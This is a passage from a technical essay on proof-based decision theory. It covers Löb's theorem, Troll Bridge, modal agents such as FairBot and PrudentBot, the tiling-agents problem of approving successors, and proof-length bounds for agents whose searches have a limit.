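Fallenstein then gave a problem that is harder to dismiss. It is the problem in which PA+100 predicted the agent correctly, with PA in place of PA+100: action 2 pays 5, and action 1 pays 10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays 0. A program hard-wired to take action 1 again gets 10. Modal UDT searching PA takes action 1 only at level 0, where PA proves everything and action 1 pays 0. PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. This choice satisfies Fallenstein's definition, which gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

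If the agent searches PA+1 while the problem still refers to PA, the level method shows that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10. If the problem instead refers to whichever system the agent searches, the agent gets 5, no matter how high in the tower that system is.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski retells Eisenstat's example as a story. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The agent gets −10 if the bridge blows up, 10 if it crosses safely, and 0 if it stays off the bridge.

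Suppose the agent is modal UDT searching PA, and that it checks crossing first for each payoff. PA proves that crossing yields −10:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing yields 10 or 0. Together with the proof in step 1, this gives a proof that the agent does not cross.
3. PA then also proves the spurious conditional that crossing yields 10. PA can verify that the agent's first search succeeds, so it proves that the agent crosses. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
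4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if "crossing yields −10" has a proof, then crossing yields −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent therefore takes the stream. PA+1 proves that a program that always crosses gets 10.

Demski objects to the agent's reasoning because the agent is certain that crossing the bridge would end in disaster, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic.

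In a version with probabilities, the decision itself looks wrong. This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes. Its chicken rule is to cross if its probability of crossing is 0, and to stay off the bridge if its probability of staying off is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays off if the two are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

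Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. Its expected payoff for crossing can't have been higher than 0, so it must have crossed because of the zero-probability rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10. The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion's payoff were −0.000001, because it is certain of the explosion and so gives no weight to the possible gain of 10.

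Demski also describes a learning agent based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved. The agent sometimes explores by acting at random, and the troll punishes crossings made this way. Demski says, without giving the proof, that the agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian argument and stop crossing.

### Is the agent mistaken?

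Demski thinks the agent's mistake is to treat its own action as an observation. He compares Troll Bridge with the smoking lesion, a standard problem in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Under evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would be evidence for, one should not smoke. According to one commenter, an onlooker who sees this agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent, while deciding, should consider only what crossing would cause.

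Other commenters defended the agent. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe. Such a proof would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which PA can do only if it is inconsistent. So the agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent. It has no stronger system in which to rule out that inconsistency, and in this respect its reasoning about itself is correct.

I find no flaw in this defence for the agent that needs proofs, and Demski came to think that agent's reasoning might be sane. But the defence does not carry over to the agent that uses probabilities, which could cross as a calculated risk. Demski illustrates the difference with a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players expose their queen, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski conceded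 that it can be sensible to take a bad-looking move as a sign of further mistakes, but maintained that this is circular when the move looks bad only because of those expected mistakes. The agent that uses probabilities has no other reason to expect an explosion.

Another defence directs the criticism at the analyst, whose figure of 10 is for a program that always takes action 1. The agent is a different program, and if its code returned 1, PA would be inconsistent. This is correct, but in Eisenstat's problem, changing the program doesn't affect the payoff from action 1. U uses the agent only by calling it, and no agent affects whether PA is consistent, so every program that returns 1 gets 10. The same is true of the first version of Troll Bridge. The defence is stronger in Fallenstein's problem, where the payoff also depends on what PA proves about the agent. Replacing the agent could change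 more than its action, so the analyst has to say which facts about provability stay fixed.

The first version of Troll Bridge is fair in the usual sense, since all programs that take the same action get the same payoff. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory still call the problem unfair. They think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that its action controls whether PA is consistent, and that the troll therefore punishes good reasoning. Demski agrees that his case depends almost entirely on whether that belief is unreasonable.

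The complaint is stronger against the version with probabilities, where the troll's response depends on why the agent crosses. The troll also has to be tailored to the agent. One reader noticed that the original argument fails if the agent crosses by default, and Demski responded by changing the troll so that it also punishes crossing by default.

Demski gives a partial reply by comparing the agent with a reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without proving anything. A troll that punishes exploratory crossings can stop such a learner from ever learning to cross. But if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses every time and does well. No initial estimate helps an agent that accepts every proof it finds, because once it finds the Löbian proof, it becomes certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

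Removing the chicken rule would block these arguments, but it would again allow spurious conditionals, which Demski considers much more common. He instead suggests that agents learn their counterfactuals from experience, so that an agent that has safely crossed many similar bridges expects to cross the next one safely. A commenter objected that such an agent would hold expectations it could refute in its own logic. Demski accepted this as necessary for crossing, since any agent whose expectations follow every provable conditional is vulnerable to the troll.

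Work on related problems has also moved from proofs to probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents keep their properties over time. They study agents that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem had obstructed earlier work on agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. The bridge problem is a different question, and probabilities alone do not help with it, because an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved still refuses to cross.

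## What happens if the agent is given the stronger system?

PA+2 proves that Slepnev's agent takes only the closed box. The agent cannot find this out by searching PA+2 itself, because that change would make it a different agent, and PA+2 cannot prove what the new agent does.

By the level method, an agent that searches PA+m and checks action 1 first takes action 1 at levels 0 to m, where PA+m is inconsistent, action 2 at level m+1, and action 1 from level m+2 on. The analyst therefore needs PA+(m+2), two levels above the agent's own system. The upgraded agent searches PA+2, so the analyst needs PA+4.

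The upgrade helps a little. The new agent can prove which action the old one takes, and it can prove that many searches in PA fail. It still can't prove that any of its own searches fails.

Changing the agent's standard of proof has the same effect as changing its system. Suppose the agent keeps PA but accepts any conclusion that PA proves on the assumption that PA is consistent. Those conclusions are exactly the theorems of PA+1, so this agent acts like one that searches PA+1.

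### An axiom that states its own consistency

One might hope to take every step at once, with an axiom that covers the system it belongs to. Let C be a sentence stating that PA+C, which is PA with C itself as an extra axiom, is consistent. The method that produces Gödel's sentence G also produces C. This asks for much less than the system S*, whose axioms stated that everything S* proves is true, but it fails too:

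1. PA+C contains PA, and a program can recognise its axioms.
2. PA+C proves Con(PA+C), because C is an axiom and states exactly that.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind does not prove its own consistency.
4. So PA+C is inconsistent, and PA refutes C.

PA+C is therefore as useless to an agent as S*. Con(PA) is safe to add to PA as an axiom because it is only about PA, which does not contain Con(PA).

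### PrudentBot's two searches

Upgrading only some of an agent's searches can be more useful than upgrading all of them. For example, PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The first search protects PrudentBot from exploitation, as FairBot's does. The second is meant to make PrudentBot defect against CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and so gives up the higher payoff from defecting. Barasz and colleagues count this as a fault and illustrate it with the common cold. A person with a cold can be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which "cooperates" by not mutating into something more dangerous, but nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

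A modal agent cannot correct this fault by looking only at how its opponent acts towards it. Suppose such an agent, X, and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot must have found a proof that X cooperates, so PA can prove that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X's formula gives the same result in both cases, so X also cooperates with CooperateBot. PrudentBot needs a third program, DefectBot, to test whether its opponent's cooperation is conditional.

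When PrudentBot (PB) meets a copy of itself, its second search has to show that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. As with FairBot, this defection is equivalent to Con(PA), so PA+1 can prove it but PA cannot. The copies then reach cooperation in four steps:

1. PA+1 ⊢ [PB(DB)=D].
2. PA can check that proof, so PA proves that the second search succeeds.
3. Only the first condition is left, so PA ⊢ [PB(PB)=C] ↔ □[PB(PB)=C].
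4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ [PB(PB)=C].

The second search needs to use a stronger system than the first. If both searches used PA, the second would fail at step 1 and the copies would defect. Using PA+1 for both would not help, because defection against DefectBot would then be equivalent to Con(PA+1), which PA+1 cannot prove.

PrudentBot's first search succeeds against CooperateBot, and its second looks for a PA+1 proof that CooperateBot defects. PA refutes that sentence, so a proof exists only if PA+1 is inconsistent. This gives PA ⊢ [PB(CB)=C] ↔ □□⊥, so PrudentBot's defection is equivalent to Con(PA+1), an axiom of PA+2.

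Barasz and colleagues note that PrudentBot's second search could use PA+n for a much larger n. It would then cooperate with more opponents and be just as safe, because its safety depends only on the first search. But the analyst would need PA+(n+1) to prove that this version defects against CooperateBot.

### Escalating searches

An agent that makes several searches in turn can apply the same idea to itself by moving to a stronger system each time a search fails, as the escalating version of modal UDT does. An agent without a chicken rule might search for proofs of these statements in order and act on the first proof it finds: a pays 10, b pays 10, a pays 5, b pays 5, a pays 0, b pays 0. In fact, b always pays 0, while a pays 5 if the agent's first search fails and 0 if it succeeds.

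If all six searches use PA, and PA is sound, the agent takes b and gets 0. PA cannot prove that the first search fails, so it cannot rule out that the agent takes a because of that search and gets 0. The search for a proof that a yields 5 therefore fails. Only the last search succeeds, and the agent then takes b.

Now let the agent use PA for its first search, PA+1 for its second, PA+2 for its third, and so on.

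1. Suppose PA proves that a pays 10. The agent then takes a and gets 0. PA can verify this, so it proves that the payoff is both 10 and 0. The first search therefore succeeds only if PA is inconsistent, and PA+1 proves that it fails.
2. Suppose PA+1 proves that b pays 10. Since b pays 0, PA+1 also proves that the agent doesn't take b. But the agent would take b on finding this proof, so PA+1 would be unsound. The second search fails.
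3. PA+2 contains PA+1, so it proves that the first search fails and hence that a pays 5. The third search finds this proof, and the agent takes a and gets 5.

PA+2, the last system the agent uses, can also prove that the second search fails, so it proves that the agent takes a. Such a proof would be impossible if the agent applied a chicken rule to PA+2's theorems. Using PA+2 for all six searches would bring the original problem back, because PA+2 can't prove that a search in PA+2 fails.

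A system one step stronger than the agent's is not always enough to prove that a search failed. If PA is sound, it has no proof of □⊥, but the statement that this search fails is ¬□□⊥, which PA+2 proves but PA+1 does not. In general, PA+m proves that PA has no proof of a closed formula exactly when the formula is false at some level below m. However many searches the agent makes, a predictor can use a system above all of them, as in the PA+100 examples.

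### Decisions as new axioms

In a discussion on LessWrong, Nesov proposed another way for an agent's system to grow. He agreed that some fixed, stronger system can anticipate all of an agent's decisions, but he thought that the agent's own decision-making is best modelled by a weaker theory, which cannot predict the next decision. After acting, the agent can observe what it did, add that fact to its axioms, and use it in later planning. If the axioms settled the decision from the start, they would make the conditionals about the other actions worthless. Adding the fact afterwards strengthens the agent's theory and keeps the conditionals meaningful for the decisions it has yet to make.

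How much an agent learns in this way depends on its code. If Slepnev's agent uses PA and checks action 2 first, A()=1 is equivalent to Con(PA), so recording that it took only the closed box would turn PA into PA+1. If the agent checks action 1 first, A()=1 excludes only level 1, so the extended system still could not prove that PA is consistent.

Another participant objected that Gödel's theorems apply to any system whose axioms a program can list, however the agent assembles it, so the procedure would not produce anything stronger than familiar systems. Nesov replied that he meant the idea mainly as a way of interpreting agents, not as a way of getting a stronger system. He did not expect to find a game that clearly required it.

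### Approving a successor

An agent becomes an analyst when it has to decide whether to hand its task to another agent that acts on proofs. *Embedded Agency* calls this the tiling agents problem and traces it to a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The problem also arises for an agent that never builds another agent, because an agent that is part of its environment has to predict its future self's behaviour as it would any other part of that environment.

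Suppose an agent M₁ has a goal G and takes an action only if S proves that the action leads to G. It considers switching on a successor, M₂, which follows the same rule and also uses S. M₁ knows M₂'s rule but not which action M₂ will choose. If M₁ could work that out, it could evaluate the action directly and would not have to trust M₂. As Demski and colleagues explain, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required an account of trust to work without such predictions, and called this requirement the Vingean principle.

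M₁'s attempt to approve M₂ then goes as follows:

1. From M₂'s code, S proves that M₂ takes an action b only if □(b→G).
2. To conclude that M₂ will achieve G, S must get from □(b→G) to b→G.
3. By Löb's theorem, S proves □(b→G) → (b→G) only if it already proves b→G.
4. M₁ doesn't know which b M₂ will choose, so S would have to prove in advance that every action open to M₂ leads to G. M₂'s judgement would then make no difference.

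This is the Löbian obstacle. M₁ cannot even rule out that M₂ will find a proof that some disastrous action is safe, because S would have to prove that a search for such a proof in S fails.

M₁ can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, S′, if S proves that the relevant theorems of S′ are true. How much weaker S′ must be depends on the goal. Suppose G is the statement that some event never happens, and a program can check whether the event occurs at any given moment. If S′ proved a false statement of this kind, it could also verify a counterexample, so it would be inconsistent. M₁ therefore only has to prove Con(S′). An agent with PA+n can approve a successor with PA+(n−1), which can approve one with PA+(n−2), and so on. After n handovers, the task reaches an agent with PA, which cannot approve another agent with PA.

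If G states that something will eventually happen, M₁ needs □φ→φ for the relevant sentences φ, where □ means provability in S′. Consistency is not enough, because PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA, when no such number exists.

Either way, each generation can prove less than the one before, although a successor is usually meant to be a better agent. If the first agent's system is strong, the chain of successors can be long. For example, ZFC proves that any finite set of its own axioms is consistent, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out. An agent that uses ZFC could therefore entrust a "never" goal to a successor that uses a very large finite part of ZFC, but not to one that uses all of it.

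Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the value of such proofs. To prove anything about its environment, an agent has to assume prior probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its memory. Hibbard considers these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. His objection applies to physical agents but doesn't affect the logical result, which would hold even if M₁ knew M₂'s code and environment perfectly.

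### Chains that keep their strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive strength. Such a sequence can suffer from the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press a button at some time. Each agent proves that its successor will make sure of this, so each leaves the button to the next, and nobody ever presses it. Every agent has then proved a false statement about the result of handing over, so their systems are unsound, even though they may all be consistent.

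Parametric polymorphism, named after functions in programming that work for any type of input, avoids this paradox. One version extends PA with a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For each formula φ, it adds the axiom

□φ(κ) → (κ>0 → φ(κ−1)),

where □ means provability in the new system itself. So if the system proves something about κ, it may conclude the same thing about κ−1. One can show by induction that every theorem of the system is true whatever number κ stands for:

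- If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so all the theorems are true.
- Suppose all the theorems are true when κ is k. If the system proves φ(κ), then φ(k) is true, which is what the new axioms require when κ is k+1. So all the theorems are true for k+1 too.

M₁ now looks for proofs that an action will prevent disaster for the next κ steps, and M₂ follows the same rule with the same system. If M₂ has proved that its action is safe for κ steps, M₁ can conclude that it is safe for κ−1 steps. M₁ checks the current step itself, which makes κ steps in total, so it can approve M₂. Trust still falls by one step with each handover, but it never runs out because κ has no fixed value.

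M₁ avoids the paradox because it must allow for κ being 0. The system cannot prove κ>0, since it would then prove its own consistency. If the goal is to press the button within κ steps, M₁ therefore can't prove that leaving the button to M₂ is good enough.

The drawback is that M₁ has to restate its goal in terms of κ. It can prove that no disaster will happen within κ steps, but not that no disaster will ever happen. An analyst outside the system can infer that none ever will, because M₁'s theorem holds for every value of κ.

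Tiling also depends on what the agent can prove about its environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, builds on a result that certain proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves in environments where they can prove some basic properties. He shows that causal graphs with a particular structure are one such environment.

### Changing what the agent has to prove

Nik Weaver proposed that agents should reason about whether a statement is assertible instead of whether it is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds to PA a predicate meaning, roughly, that one is justified in asserting a sentence. The extended system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible, but it does not prove in general that assertible sentences are true. If it did, it would prove □φ→φ for every φ, and therefore, by Löb's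 theorem, every φ.

An agent that uses this system must be willing to act when it concludes that "this action leads to G" is assertible. The system can't fully justify that policy. For instance, it can't prove that ⊥ is not assertible, because that result and its theorem about itself would together prove its own consistency.

Weaver's method works when a second agent reports that a particular action meets the required standard, because the first agent only has to accept that one judgement. Giving the second agent general permission to act is harder, because the first must then affirm in advance every judgement the second might make. Weaver therefore lets the second agent think but not act. A self-modifying machine could do something similar by protecting parts of its source code from being rewritten. The second agent can then reason better than the first, but the first still has to carry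 out every action, so it has not really delegated the task.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the logic of belief. Löb's theorem depends on self-referential sentences and the three Hilbert–Bernays–Löb conditions. The usual logics of belief satisfy versions of these conditions and also require an agent's beliefs to be consistent. Ahrenbach shows that these logics become inconsistent if the agent can think about self-referential sentences. He drops the counterpart of □φ → □□φ, so an agent may believe something without believing that it believes it. Instead, he requires that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it doesn't know φ.

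This blocks Löb's theorem, but the part of the logic that deals with knowledge still leads to a contradiction, because it keeps the rules that whatever an agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be the sentence "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, D would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know D. This proves D, so D is a theorem and the agent knows it. Philosophers call this contradiction the knower paradox, and it doesn't depend on the condition that Ahrenbach gave up.

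An agent that acts on proofs in PA could not adopt his solution either. PA proves □φ → □□φ because checking a proof is a routine calculation, and no choice of axioms for belief can change that.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. Logical induction gives such agents a form of self-trust. Roughly, a logical inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is about p or more. It doesn't need to see the later reasoning. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, so it may fail at any particular time.

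*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers similar trust for a heuristic estimator, which would revise its estimates in response to arguments that fall short of proof. If it learned that a good argument for some conclusion exists, it could adjust its estimate without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but nobody can test the idea properly without a clearer account of how the estimator would work.

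Logical induction by itself does not solve the problem of approving a successor. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, while an updateless agent is supposed to follow the plan that is best according to its early beliefs. Size is also a problem. At any time, the inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences. The inductor therefore has not worked out probabilities for what its own later beliefs might be. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification to address the size problem. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory did not lead to a tiling theorem.

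Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for updateless agents that maximise expected utility, where tiling means that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The easiest case is an agent that chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) at once. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, every policy that involves self-modification has an equally good alternative that does not. But this agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust another decision.

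An agent that chooses each response separately has to trust its other decisions, and it can fail to coordinate with them. Suppose it must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, pressing red looks better on this one too. Such an agent would have a good reason to modify itself, so any tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

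The most informative theorem satisfies the Vingean principle. The agent knows that its later choice will maximise expected utility, but not which action it will choose. The theorem applies only to self-modifications that change a single response, and assumes that the agent can form sensible expectations about its own expectations. It also assumes that the agent values "whatever I will judge best" at least as highly as it would value the best action if it knew which one that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

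*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that last assumption by letting the agent underestimate its later choice by up to some amount ε. The error does not grow through the proof, so no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. For the agent to tile, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the later choices that a self-modification could affect. The argument does not guarantee this.

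## Do programs that run on real computers need a stronger analyst?

The agents described so far search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. A real program has to stop searching at some point and return an answer. Its own system can prove what that answer is, because PA proves the output of every program that halts. The run is a finite list of states, each following from the one before by a fixed rule, and PA can check every step. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, attribute this to Gödel's representability theorem, by which every computation that terminates has a derivation that records it.

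*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version of FairBot with a limit on its search. FairBot_k cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. Only finitely many strings have k symbols or fewer, so if none of them proves that the opponent cooperates, PA can prove this by checking each one. PA therefore proves that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. For the original FairBot, which searches without a limit, the same result required PA+1.

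### Slepnev's agent with a limit on its search

Suppose Slepnev's agent applies its chicken rule to proofs of at most N symbols, and searches slightly shorter proofs for payoffs. The difference in length leaves room to turn a proof of a wrong payoff into a proof that the agent won't take the action. Call this agent A_N, and let it check action 1 first.

1. Suppose PA proves A_N()≠1 in at most N symbols. The agent then takes action 1. Since it halts, PA also proves A_N()=1, so PA is inconsistent.
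2. Suppose PA has no such proof but proves A_N()≠2 in at most N symbols. The agent then takes action 2. Since it halts, PA also proves A_N()=2, so PA is again inconsistent.
3. If PA is consistent, the chicken rule therefore never applies and the agent finds no wrong payoffs. If N is large enough for it to find the right ones, it takes only the closed box.

The argument assumes only that PA is consistent, and it works the same way for any number of actions. Without the limit, each extra action required another consistency axiom. The limit also corrects the behaviour of the agent that uses PA+¬Con(PA). That agent took both boxes when its search was unlimited, but with a limit it takes only the closed box, because its system is consistent.

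For each such N, PA proves A_N()=1 from the record of the run. The agent can't find this proof. If the proof were much shorter than N symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of A_N()≠2 within the limit, and the chicken rule would apply. An analyst working in PA can use the longer proof, so the analyst needs longer proofs than the agent can find, but not a stronger formal system.

### How much shorter the proofs become

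The record of a run can be far too long to write down. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, note that the number of possible proofs to check grows exponentially with the length limit. Even an alphabet of two symbols gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols.

PA can do much better than this. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot if PA proves no contradiction within slightly more than k symbols, and if it defects, then PA proves none within slightly fewer than k. The length of the shortest proof that FairBot_k defects therefore depends on the answer to a question Harvey Friedman asked in 1979: how long is the shortest proof in a formal system S that S proves no contradiction within n symbols?

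Friedman showed that any proof in S that S has no proof of a contradiction of at most n symbols must itself have at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0. His argument is a finite version of Gödel's, and uses a sentence meaning "I have no proof in S of at most n symbols". If S had such a proof, S could verify it and so refute the sentence it had just proved, which is impossible if S is consistent. The sentence is therefore true, and all its proofs in S have more than n symbols. S can derive this sentence in a few steps from the statement that S has no short proof of a contradiction, so every proof of that statement must be long too.

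Pavel Pudlák found an upper bound that is polynomial in n, which means that some fixed power of n limits the length. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reports that this bound covers both PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* gives the proof for systems with finitely many axioms:

1. A proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. S can define truth for these formulas, although it can't define truth for all its sentences at once.
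2. S proves that the axioms are true by this definition and that the rules of inference preserve truth.
3. S then shows, for one size after another up to n, that every line in a proof of that size is true.
4. The sentence 0=1 is not true, so it doesn't appear in any of these proofs.

S+Con(S) doesn't need any of this, because one of its axioms is that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in S. It only has to substitute n into that axiom. The resulting proof has about log n symbols, because writing n takes about log n digits. A billion, for example, has 30 binary digits.

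The gap widens if the limit is the result of a short calculation. Let f be a fast-growing function that S can prove always returns a value, such as a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. Pudlák shows that any proof in S that S has no contradiction within f(n) symbols must have a length of at least some fixed power of f(n), while a proof in S+Con(S) takes only about log n symbols. A FairBot with such a limit would eventually halt, so PA can prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. Nobody could write that proof out, even for small n, but an analyst with PA+1 could prove the same thing in a few pages.

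Other additions to a formal system can shorten proofs as much as consistency axioms do. Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving from one order of arithmetic to the next shortens some proofs by more than any computable function can bound. Buss says in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* that Gödel never published a proof, but later logicians supplied several. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski proved in 1971 that adding any axiom α that PA cannot prove has the same effect. Suppose a computable function did bound how much α shortens proofs. With α as an axiom, "α or φ" has a short proof for every sentence φ, so the function would limit how far one had to search to learn whether PA also proves "α or φ". PA proves it exactly when PA+¬α proves φ, so the search would decide whether PA+¬α proves φ, which no program can do for every φ.

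The analyst's system may even be weaker than the agent's. Freund and Pakhomov observe that a very weak system can check all the proofs up to a given length, if it doesn't matter how long this takes. Pudlák conjectures that if T proves Con(S), no polynomial in n limits the length of S's shortest proofs that T has no contradiction within n symbols. If so, a PA analyst would need very long proofs to analyse a FairBot that searches PA+1 with a moderate limit. Proving the conjecture would also prove P≠NP, the unproven claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

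*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes how such results would affect a sceptic who trusts only a weak system. Any proof she accepted would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself, so it might not persuade her to stop looking for a contradiction.

But analysing a system stronger than PA does not always require such long proofs. Freund and Pakhomov add a "slow" consistency axiom to PA. This axiom is weaker than Con(PA), but PA still cannot prove it. They show that PA can prove, in length polynomial in n, that the extended system has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols.

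### Guarantees for every limit at once

For each k, PA has a separate proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot. PA does not prove the single statement that FairBot_k defects for every k, because that statement implies Con(PA), as does the statement that the unlimited FairBot defects. PA+1 proves the general statement in a few lines.

An unsound system can prove the correct outcome of every individual run and still prove a false general claim about those runs. For example, PA+¬Con(PA) correctly proves, for each particular k, that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, but it also proves that FairBot_k cooperates with DefectBot for some k.

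Kang and Kim make a similar distinction in computer security. One successful attack shows that a program is unsafe, but however many attacks fail, showing that it is safe takes a proof that covers every possible attack. They also show that if no program can decide which programs are vulnerable, any computable method that tries a limited number of attacks on each program, however well chosen, will wrongly pass infinitely many vulnerable ones.

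### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

PA can prove some general statements about FairBot_k without help. For large enough k, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other. One might expect both to defect, because each seems to be waiting for the other and so both searches would run out. Critch says that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and that none of them answered correctly at first.

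Löb's theorem does not prove this directly, because it is about proofs of any length, and FairBot_k ignores proofs of more than k symbols. Critch therefore proved a version for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

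How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols PA needs to verify that a proof of a given length exists. Critch expects this number to be roughly proportional to the proof's length in practical systems, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

The argument follows the proof of Löb's theorem but also bounds the lengths of the proofs involved. It uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but is small enough that PA can verify a proof of g(k) symbols in far fewer than f(k) symbols. It then uses a formula ψ(k), constructed so that PA proves it equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

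1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. PA can verify this, and the two proofs together give a proof of p(k). If k is large, that proof has fewer than f(k) symbols, so p(k) is true by the theorem's assumption.
2. PA can carry out step 1 for all large k at once. The result is the statement equivalent to ψ(k), so PA has a single proof that ψ(k) holds for all large k.
3. Substituting a particular k into that proof adds only about log k symbols. If k is large, ψ(k) therefore has a proof of at most g(k) symbols.
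4. By step 1, p(k) is true for all large k.

For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate and f(k) is k. PA proves from the code that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the programs find it and cooperate. By the theorem, they therefore cooperate for every k above the threshold. Each copy needs a proof of only about log k symbols, because it can take the general proof and fill in its own k. PA proves this general result but not the one about DefectBot, because cooperation here depends on searches that succeed.

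Critch also proves that many different programs cooperate with each other. Their search limits may differ, and because each program's code includes its limit, a proof about an opponent with a very large limit could be too long for a program with a small one to find. He avoids this by letting each program search further when its opponent's code is longer. If this extra allowance grows fast enough, any two programs that cooperate when they find a proof that their opponent will cooperate do cooperate with each other, once both limits are large enough. The programs can be written in different languages and may also cooperate for other reasons.

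FairBot_k is also safe from exploitation by any opponent that halts, assuming only that PA is consistent. If the opponent defects, the record of its run gives a proof in PA that it defects, so a consistent PA cannot also prove that it cooperates.

### Why the order of the search matters

A program with a limited search acts on the first suitable proof it finds, and even a valid proof can lead to a bad choice. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev describes an agent that gets 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A separate program, Q, gives the agent a proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works out what to do by itself.

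Q searches for a proof of X, the statement that the agent gets 5 if it takes action 1 and at most 5 otherwise.

1. Suppose X has a proof. Q then finds it and gives it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof and takes action 1, which pays 5.
3. The first half of X is then true, and so is the second, because the agent did take action 1.
4. The system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if X has a proof, X is true.
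5. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof.

Q therefore finds a proof of X, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. The system is sound and the agent has checked every line of the proof, but the choice of proof determined the action. Slepnev concludes that a proof searcher can be unsafe for this kind of agent even if its proofs are guaranteed to be valid.

A searcher can also behave badly by accident. If the environment runs a long calculation before it pays the 10, a searcher that starts with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs may find the spurious proof first, because the calculation lengthens only the ordinary proof. *Embedded Agency* describes such a case. If the calculation instead ended in a payoff of 0, the same spurious argument would lead the agent to the right action.

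Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how the search order determines the choice for agents that have no chicken rule and try possible payoffs in a fixed order. His agents use a halting oracle, but the effect occurs because PA can prove which proof the agent would find first. The choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for it. An action beats one with a higher true payoff if its own true payoff and first-tried payoff are both higher than the other's first-tried payoff. The agent takes the only action that beats every action with a higher true payoff and is not beaten by any action with a lower one.

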